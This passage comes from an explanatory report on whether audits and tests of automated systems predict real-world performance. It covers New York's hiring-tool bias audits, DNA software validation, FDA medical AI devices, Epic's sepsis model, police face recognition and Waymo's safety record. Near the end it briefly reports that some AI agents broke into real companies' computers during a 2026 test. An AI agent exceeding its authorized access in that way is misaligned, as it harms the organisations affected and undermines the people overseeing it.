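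Auditors could easily narrow these ranges by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 45 of the 100 in the example, it rejected only 55, so at most 55 rejected women could be missing from the data. The same method would then give a lowest possible ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.76.

Some companies made claims about their results that such data can't support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

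### One problem or seventeen?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach" and said there had not been many complaints.

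On 2 December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement during the law's first two years and concluded that it was ineffective. The department had looked at 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the law and produced all the silent duplicates that Gerchick and colleagues found.

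The 17 are potential violations, and no court or agency has ruled on them. One company may account for several, so the number doesn't show how many of the 32 companies had problems. Still, the difference between one and 17 is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the rules.

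The sample also leaves out the companies most likely to be breaking the law. The department took its 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the ACLU, which listed companies that had posted audits, so employers that used a covered tool but posted nothing were left out. The review can therefore show that the department missed faults in published audits, but not how many employers ignore the law.

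Complaints were supposed to reveal such employers, but Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the department received only two about automated hiring tools during the period. The state's auditors found one likely reason when they tried to complain through the city's 311 helpline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants also may not know that the employer used a tool, especially if the employer failed to send the required notice.

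The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, get technical advice, monitor the yearly audits and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why people complain so rarely, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state had found. These refusals matter more than the number of accepted recommendations, because handling complaints better won't achieve much if hardly anyone complains.

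### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a more aggressive agency with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

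It is less clear how far this has reached Local Law 144. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, reviewed the law in August and mentioned no penalty under it. They warned employers not to take "quiet enforcement activity" as a sign of low risk. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill from May 2026 would create a city office for AI with an online complaint portal, which would address the problem with the helpline.

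Other states have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in employment decisions in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It also requires them to tell employees when they use AI for such decisions. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits. Courts there may consider evidence of bias testing when someone sues, which gives employers a reason to test their tools well.

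Gerchick and colleagues would keep mandatory audits but strengthen them. They want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency to publish every audit in one place and keep the old ones. They would also extend audits to characteristics such as age and disability, and require a version number for each tool. Without version numbers, a reader who sees a ratio rise from 0.75 to 0.85 can't tell whether the vendor improved the tool or the auditor used different data. A public register would probably help the most for its cost, because the city could see who had filed an audit without searching hundreds of websites.

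### A standard for DNA software

Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA samples that may contain material from several people. An analyst enters data from a crime scene sample and a suspect, along with settings. The software returns a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA evidence is under two explanations. For a three-person mixture, one explanation might be that the DNA came from the suspect and two unknown people, and the other that it came from three unknown people. A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed.

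Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory must test it on samples whose contributors are known, a process called "internal validation". ASB 018, a 2020 standard from the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, sets requirements for these tests, which should show which kinds of sample the software works well enough on. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted the software's compliance with standards, including the ASB's, in favour of admitting the evidence.

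Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treat internal validations as audits and use ASB 018 as a test case for AI audit standards more generally. They took five public reports, more than 280 pages in all, from laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. They first listed every action that the standard says a laboratory "shall" take and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five reports could be read as compliant. They then worked out what the standard is meant to achieve, from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and compared the reports with those aims. The reports fell short at each of five stages of an audit:

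| Stage | Aim of the standard | What the reports showed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with its user, on samples like those in real cases | Two laboratories replaced the analysts' estimates with the true number of contributors |
| Criteria | Decide in advance what counts as acceptable performance | Laboratories expected "high" ratios for true contributors but didn't define "high" |
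| Measurement | Test enough samples of enough types | All five tested accuracy only on samples from one person |
| Judgement | Identify unacceptable results and limit the software's use accordingly | No laboratory used the failures it observed to rule out any type of sample |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check the work | Reports described samples as "varying", often without giving the ranges |

### When the analyst miscounts

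The clearest example is the number of people whose DNA is in a sample, which the analyst has to estimate and enter into the software. This number is hard to estimate because people often share variants of the DNA at the tested locations. Each person has at most two variants at a location, so five people could leave up to ten, but if only eight are visible, four people could account for them.

In one of the New York reports, analysts underestimated the number of contributors for 25 of 40 five-person samples. The laboratory noted that the software wrongly pointed away from a true contributor in several of the samples where analysts had made this mistake. Analysts working on real cases don't know the true number of contributors, but the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories knew it because they had mixed the samples themselves, and they avoided such mistakes in their main performance tests by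 entering it.

Suppose, using invented error rates, that the software misses 2% of true contributors when the analyst enters the right number of contributors and 20% when the number is too low. If analysts enter too low a number for 25 of 40 samples, the overall miss rate is 0.375 × 2% + 0.625 × 20%, or about 13%. A laboratory that always entered the true number in its tests would report 2%. A supplier would make a similar mistake if it tested its CV tool on text that its staff had typed out correctly, but the tool in use relied on a file reader that loses some of the text.

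The New York laboratory also argued that a trained analyst would notice certain odd results and rerun the software with a correction, but it didn't test whether analysts do notice them. In Colorado, the software's developer appears to have done at least part of the validation, so the laboratory's own analysts may not have made the estimates.

Without criteria set in advance, almost any result can pass. In the Maryland laboratory's tests, the software wrongly linked as many as 1.3% of non-contributors to a sample and missed as many as 16% of true contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but the report gives no limit above which either error rate would have been too high. The New York laboratory described some false positives as "not a failure" of the software.

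Some laboratories did limit how they would present results. One laboratory would call any likelihood ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 inconclusive. This rule protects defendants against weak false positives, but not strong ones, which are more likely when a suspect shares many DNA variants with a true contributor, as close relatives do. Limiting the types of sample that analysts may process would address that risk more directly.

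### How far the DNA findings extend

Five reports are a small sample, and all concern one product, STRmix. Its makers say 91 American laboratories use it, so Jin and colleagues estimate that about 100 such reports exist. Submission to the repository they used is voluntary, and laboratories that publish their reports may differ from those that don't. Other laboratories have also set limits on use, and the courts in *Ortiz* and *Johnston* relied on those limits to exclude evidence.

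Three of the five reports are older than ASB 018, and only the Maryland report claims to follow it, so they can't show how laboratories changed their work in response to the standard. They do suggest that laboratories could have met it with little change to what they were already doing.

The researchers also chose the most permissive reading of every unclear requirement, to find out how poor an audit the wording would allow. When the standard called for appropriate samples, for instance, they accepted any statement in the report that the samples were appropriate. An accreditation assessor might read the same clause more strictly and reject some of the reports, so the study doesn't establish that all five laboratories would pass a real assessment.

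Some of the standard's aims are also the researchers' interpretation. The aim of limiting software use is well supported, because the factsheet describes validation as establishing the range of DNA profiles for which the program works. The aim of having laboratories test against their customers' expectations has weaker support, mainly a sentence in the foreword about giving customers confidence in the results. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, so they know the subject unusually well but also have an established position in disputes about it.

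### The words that left room

ASB 018 often uses a weak verb after "shall". Laboratories "shall" *address* accuracy, *include* an evaluation of the settings that users enter, and *consider* the effect of a wrong number of contributors. A laboratory can consider an effect without measuring it. The Palm Beach laboratory partly cited its validation of an earlier version of the software instead of measuring precision for the new version.

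Other gaps arise because the standard puts requirements that depend on each other, such as those for accuracy and user settings, in separate clauses. A laboratory can satisfy both clauses by measuring accuracy with perfect settings, then changing the settings in a separate experiment and noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down. It still won't know how often the software is wrong when analysts choose the settings. The standard's definition of the "system" encourages this, because it covers software and hardware but not the analyst.

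The standard also leaves out steps that its requirements depend on. Samples must represent the cases that the laboratory intends to analyse, but the laboratory doesn't have to write down what those cases are. The definition of validation mentions "predetermined specifications", but no clause requires anyone to set them. The number of tests must be "sufficient", but the standard sets no minimum and doesn't require the laboratory to explain its choice. To test precision, Maryland used one four-person sample, while one of the New York validations used eight samples with two to five contributors.

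Jin and colleagues recommend that standards writers state the intended results clearly, then ask what is the least an organisation could do to satisfy each clause. Clauses should name who does the work, set minimum activities and require the preliminary steps. For example, a stricter version of the clause on user settings might read: "The laboratory's own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors, and the laboratory shall report error rates based on those estimates." An assessor could check who made the estimates and whether the laboratory reported the error rates.

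There are good reasons to leave some wording flexible. Laboratories differ in their equipment and in the samples they receive, so requiring a minimum number of five-person mixtures might waste the time of a laboratory that never analyses them. Auditors sometimes need to use judgement in unusual cases. Organisations are also more likely to adopt a standard that fits the way they work.

Local Law 144 is another argument for flexibility, because its precise formula is part of the problem. The median is easy to calculate and check, but it can hide differences at the cut-off an employer uses. An auditor with more freedom could have chosen a better measure. The formula also didn't make auditors' calculations consistent. An impact ratio can't be higher than 1 by definition, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

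Jin and colleagues propose fixing the steps but letting each laboratory set some of the numbers. A laboratory could choose its own range of samples and limit for false negatives, as long as it wrote them down before testing and reported whether it met them. A lax laboratory could still choose an easy limit, but a judge or an opposing expert could see and challenge it. The same approach would suit ISO's requirement for "appropriate" treatment of each risk in AI testing. A supplier could decide how large a gap between groups it would accept, but would have to publish the figure.

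They also want people other than a standard's users to help write it. Laboratories have reason to prefer tests that use few resources, while defence lawyers would probably ask for more documentation because they have to challenge the results in court. To do that, they need to read the validation reports, but the public repository had only five of the roughly 100 expected for STRmix.

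## Do medical, face recognition and driving systems perform in use as they did in tests?

A test that follows its standard closely can still mislead buyers about how a system will perform, because the test cases may differ from those the system handles in use. Medical devices, face recognition and driverless cars all have established rules or methods for testing. Unlike most hiring tools, they also have published evidence of how the products performed after release.

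### One detector in two places

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the patients who have a disease (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Its developer tests it at a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease. A general hospital then starts using it on patients, 2% of whom have the disease.

| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic | General hospital |
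|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 90% of 200 = 180 | 90% of 20 = 18 |
| False alarms | 5% of 800 = 40 | 5% of 980 = 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180/220 = 82% | 18/67 = 27% |

The last row is precision, which doctors call positive predictive value. If *p* is the share of patients with the disease, known as its prevalence, then:

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

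The detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in both places, and the clinic's test was valid. But a hospital doctor who expected 82% of alarms to be correct would find that nearly three in four were false, and might start to ignore them all. If the supplier reports sensitivity and specificity as well as precision, a buyer can put its own prevalence into the formula and estimate beforehand what share of alarms will be false.

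Sensitivity and specificity can change too. Patients at a specialist clinic may have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, and a hospital's scanner may produce images that differ from those in the test. These are examples of distribution shift, a difference between a system's test data and the data it processes in use. No formula corrects for this, so the hospital has to test the detector on its own patients.

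### What medical devices need before release

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes three routes to authorisation. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is usually for devices that could cause serious injury.

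Of the 691 AI devices that Lin and colleagues examined, 668 (97%) went through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require independent clinical evidence for every new device. About a third of the AI devices that used this route descend from a device without AI. A manufacturer can even compare its product with a device that has since been voluntarily recalled.

The main international guidance is *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Several of its ten principles address the problem in the example above. Test data should represent the intended patients and be independent of the training data, including in the hospitals and equipment they come from. Developers should also test the device together with its users.

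Good evidence supports that last principle. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the advice didn't significantly protect them. Testing the model alone would not have shown how far clinicians followed its mistakes.

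The principles contain no minimum sample sizes or error limits, and are presented as a call to action for standards bodies and regulators. More detailed texts are unfinished. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), which builds on the principles, is a draft. FDA draft guidance from January 2025, summarised by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), covers what manufacturers should submit for AI devices. The FDA has listed it among the documents it plans to finalise. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI.

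A manufacturer can still set itself a demanding test. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, came through the De Novo route and works without a doctor's help. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* reports that the device's main trial had preset targets of more than 85% sensitivity and more than 82.5% specificity. The device achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below the target. Readers can judge this because they have both the target and the interval, which they didn't have in the DNA laboratories' reports.

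### How much clinical evidence devices have

Few AI devices come with evidence of that kind. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public information on 903 devices authorised by August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 (56%). Another 218 had no such study, according to their summaries, and the summaries for the remaining 180 had no information either way.

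Even the 505 studies are hard to assess. Twelve were randomised trials, 41 followed patients forward in time without randomisation, and 193 used existing records. The public documents didn't give the design of the other 259. Only 29% of the studies had information on results by sex and 23% by age, so a hospital with mostly elderly patients usually couldn't find out how well a device worked for them.

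Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. This probably understates how much testing took place, because the team found trials through links in FDA summaries. Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 devices with randomised or other prospective studies in a smaller sample. Only three of the 1,357 devices had trials that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival. Lin and colleagues, using a different method, also found just three devices with data on patient outcomes, so the shortage of outcome data is better established than the shortage of trials.

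A medical device can be accurate without helping patients. For example, a device with excellent sensitivity might detect a disease an hour before a doctor would have, but the patient is no better off if the treatment is the same and works equally well.

These studies can't show what manufacturers submitted to the FDA in confidence. But hospitals, which have to decide whether a device suits their patients, can't see that evidence either.

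### Do devices without clinical studies fail more often?

Recalls provide one check on the evidence from before release. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

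*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices that used the 510(k) route.

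Hardware probably explains part of the gap in recall rates between devices with and without clinical studies, so the gap does not show that the studies prevent two-thirds of recalls. In the Ren sample, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment and only 2.1% of those that are software alone. Equipment can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The recalls that Lin and colleagues list include one for a faulty locking mechanism and another for grease that left marks on head scans. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year, but not for hardware.

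Ren and colleagues did include hardware in their model. For a typical device that combines software and equipment, they estimated a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study (95% interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). The intervals largely overlap, although the method also pulls uncertain effects towards zero, which may have narrowed the gap. The two studies can't confirm each other because they cover largely the same devices. Together they give a reason to suspect that devices without a clinical study fail more often, but not a reliable estimate of how much more.

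### Reports of harm

The FDA also collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, so these products aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

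All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 73% lacked information on whether the person reporting was a health professional. Only two reports concerned deaths, and neither caller blamed the device. One caller reported his wife's death and mentioned her many other health problems.

The larger problem is that the FDA designed the reporting system for hardware, where a malfunction is obvious, as with a cracked probe. A model that misses more cancers in one hospital than in another may be running as its developer intended, and a doctor who sees patients one at a time may never notice the pattern. Such failures are therefore unlikely to reach the database.

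*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a republished Reuters investigation, described injuries during operations that used AI devices. One device was TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery to which its maker had added machine learning. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports about AI devices, at least 115 of which mentioned software or algorithm problems, according to Ground News' article of the same title. Integra LifeSciences, the company behind TruDi, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using it and that there is "no credible evidence" linking the AI to injuries.

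The reports can't settle that dispute because, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out, they rarely distinguish the AI's role from that of the hardware or the user, and they don't record how often people use each device. A hundred injuries in a thousand operations would be alarming, but a hundred in ten million might be fewer than surgeons would have caused without the device.

### Epic's sepsis model, before and after

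Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, which had no FDA clearance.

In an outside test published in 2021, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were right, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. It raised alarms for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Its AUC (area under the ROC curve) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83 across several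 outside tests, so the same product was no better than guessing in one setting and good in another.

One likely reason is that the model counted antibiotics as a warning sign. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model was partly predicting what they already knew. Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and Epic can adjust it to each hospital's past records.

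Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they chose the cut-off at which the model found 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
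| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were reasonably accurate. The second version also performed better than the first at every site. When the researchers ran the first version in the background on the same patients, its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84.

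The table also shows the effect of prevalence in real hospitals. The model was best at separating patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of its alarms was right there than in Oregon, because sepsis was much less common. With MetroHealth's specificity and Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of the alarms would have been right. The cut-offs also differed widely, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. With Emory's cut-off, the model would have missed many of the cases it found at Michigan.

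The 60% overstates the share of sepsis cases the model found, because the researchers, on Epic's advice, left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model found about 42% of the total. Alarms may also have influenced the results, because the study counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alarm could prompt. The number of sepsis cases didn't rise after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests this effect was small. The study didn't test whether the alarms saved lives.

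Flaws in the model probably explain much of version 1's poor performance, but hospitals could have discovered the problem sooner by testing the model on their own patients. Methods for this already existed, yet Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly start using such tools without testing them locally. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, even though its poor results had been published.

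### Testing face recognition

Face recognition has a longer history of formal testing. The main international standard is the ISO/IEC 19795 series on biometric performance. Part 1 covers how to plan a test, calculate error rates and report the conditions and the uncertainty. Part 10, from 2024, covers differences between demographic groups. The series distinguishes three types of test. Technology tests run software on stored images, scenario tests use volunteers in a simulated setting, and operational tests examine a system in real use. The series doesn't set a maximum error rate.

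NIST runs the best-known technology tests of face recognition. Developers can submit software at any time, and NIST runs it on large collections of images that the developers haven't seen. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms and found that, when comparing two photographs, many produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Asian and Black faces than for white faces. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference. The tests therefore help buyers choose an algorithm, but they can't cover a police force's own cameras, lighting and settings.

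London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST's results that they had a high-performing algorithm, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). They still asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test how it performed in policing. NPL designed its tests to conform to ISO/IEC 19795-1 (National Physical Laboratory, 2023).

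In live face recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The software scores each comparison for similarity and raises an alert when the score is above a threshold chosen by the police. At a threshold of 0.60, the system recognised 89% of the people it should have, and with a watchlist of 10,000 it gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported that false alerts became more common at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and that Black people received significantly more of them.

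Even if a system wrongly flags only one in 6,000 passers-by, it can produce about as many false alerts as correct ones, because few passers-by are on a watchlist. If 60,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the list, the police can expect about nine correct alerts and ten false ones. Officers need to know this before they stop anyone, because they might otherwise treat an alert as near proof of identity.

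The standard was useful here because the NPL found a range of settings in which the imbalance became a problem, and the police could choose a threshold above that range. The results gave the Met the confidence to resume live face recognition, which it had paused. Campaigners replied that the accuracy still wasn't high enough. The 2023 test covered one supplier's software, so its results don't carry over to other products. The NPL has since tested another live system, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*.

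### When the police didn't like the safer setting

British police also search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs for people who resemble a suspect in, for example, a CCTV image. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the NPL to test this system too. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, gives the false positive identification rates, meaning how often a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a match anyway:

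| Group | False positive rate | About one search in |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 2,500 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 25 |
| Black | 5.5% | 18 |

These figures are for a lower threshold and don't describe the system at every setting. At that threshold, a search for a Black person who wasn't in the database was almost 140 times as likely to produce an innocent suspect as the same search for a white person. A single average for all groups would not show this difference.

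The police could already reduce the problem by raising the threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied against the more accurate version because it gave them fewer potential suspects. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

The forces had reasons for their choice, since some of the lost matches would have been correct and an officer is supposed to check each match before acting on it. But a false match harms different people from those who benefit from an extra lead, and the police made the choice largely in private. The ICO, which regulates data protection, had regular contact with the Home Office and the police, yet according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it learned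 of the bias only in the week before its statement of 5 December. The APCC, which represents the elected officials who oversee the police, concluded that forces had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

The NPL found the bias and measured its size, so the failure came after the testing. ISO/IEC 19795 helps a laboratory report error rates at each threshold, but doesn't determine who may choose the threshold, what difference between groups is acceptable or whom the police must tell.

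The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it describes as having "no statistically significant" bias, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. But a small test could miss a real bias. If a laboratory ran 1,000 searches for people from one group and found no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. That is more than seven times the old system's rate for white people. The Home Office could show whether its test was large enough by publishing the number of searches and a confidence interval for each group's false match rate, at the threshold the police will use.

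### A safety argument for driverless cars

Fixed tests suit driverless cars even less well, because nobody can list every situation on the road. Developers who follow UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American organisation UL, write a safety case instead. This is a structured argument, with evidence for every claim, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Under UL 4600, a developer that claims its car can handle roadworks on freeways would have to define the kinds of roadworks the claim covers, identify what could go wrong in each, and show results from simulation and road tests. It would also have to explain why those tests resemble the conditions the car will meet. The standard provides long lists of hazards to consider. It also calls for an independent assessment and for developers to collect measurements in use that would reveal a wrong assumption. It doesn't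 require a particular number of test miles or set a maximum crash rate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the AI components of road vehicles, such as a neural network that recognises traffic cones. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO publishes faster than a full standard. Developers derive safety requirements for each component, check that the training and test data cover the relevant conditions, and assemble the evidence into a safety argument. The two documents can be used together, with ISO/PAS 8800 supporting the part of the safety case that depends on AI.

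United Nations rules go further because authorities use them to approve vehicles. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant driver supervision. The manufacturer must show that the system avoids collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. The approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads. UN working groups have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, which relies more on safety cases and monitoring than Regulation 157 does.

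In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of using this approval system, and UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary. States can still decide which companies may run driverless services. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits.

### Waymo's average and its exceptions

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, has the largest record of driverless travel in the country. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference this large over that distance.

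The record is less informative about deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so ordinary traffic would cause only around three deaths over the same distance. Even a much safer or more dangerous fleet could differ from that by just a few deaths.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reported two more recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

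On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, though they may still use other roads there. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones and that one had tried to pass a police "traffic break", in which officers hold back traffic. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety".

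Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order doesn't apply. Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once in 2026 because of safety problems on highways, so whatever it changed after that pause hadn't been enough.

### How both can be true

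The 82% is an average over all the roads Waymo drove, so a rare situation hardly affects it. Suppose, using invented rates, that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on every kind of road. Over 270 million miles, they would have 270 crashes, and driverless cars with 82% fewer would have about 49. Now suppose that freeway work zones make up 0.1% of the distance and that driverless cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers there. The driverless cars would have 2.7 crashes in work zones instead of the human drivers' 0.27, but the overall reduction would only fall from 82% to 81%.

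Crash statistics can also miss a hazard. According to Waymo, the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not affect its crash rate. But a car may enter closed lanes several times without harm before it hits a worker, and regulators who relied on the crash rate would learn of the fault only after that injury. Waymo also opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets.

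The average is still the right figure for some decisions. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi for a trip across town has good reason to rely on it, and a city that banned Waymos because of the freeway incidents would probably have more injuries on its streets. But a road worker behind a line of cones needs to know how the cars behave when they reach the cones.

No American rule obliges Waymo to follow UL 4600, so the freeway incidents don't show that the standard failed. They illustrate why a safety case ties each claim to a stated use. A developer that learns its cars sometimes enter work zones should withdraw its claim about freeways, but can keep its claim about city streets if the same fault doesn't arise there. The DMV's order imposed the same distinction, but only after repeated incidents.

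The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. More ordinary miles would be poor evidence that it has done so. By the rule of three, 300 passes through work zones without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail in fewer than about 1% of passes, provided the 300 resemble the closures the cars will meet later. If nearly all had rows of cones in daylight, the result would be little evidence of how the cars would handle a closure at night, with a police car across the lane and an officer waving a torch.

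## Do test results for language models and agents hold in use?

Waymo tests its cars as complete vehicles, but most published scores for language models come from testing the model alone. Customers use a product built around the model, and the product's other parts can make the results better or worse. Testing is even harder when the product is an agent that takes actions itself. In 2026, some agents broke into real companies' computers during a test.

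### What surrounds the model

Suppose the supplier of the CV-screening tool adds a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about applicants. The supplier rents a language model from a large developer and builds the rest of the product itself.

| Part of the product | What it does | A fault that a test of the model alone could miss |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's question | An instruction to be brief makes the model leave out qualifications |
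| Retrieved documents | Adds passages that a search has found | The search finds the CV of someone with the same name |
| Tools | Let the model use other software, such as a calendar | The model invites the wrong applicant to an interview |
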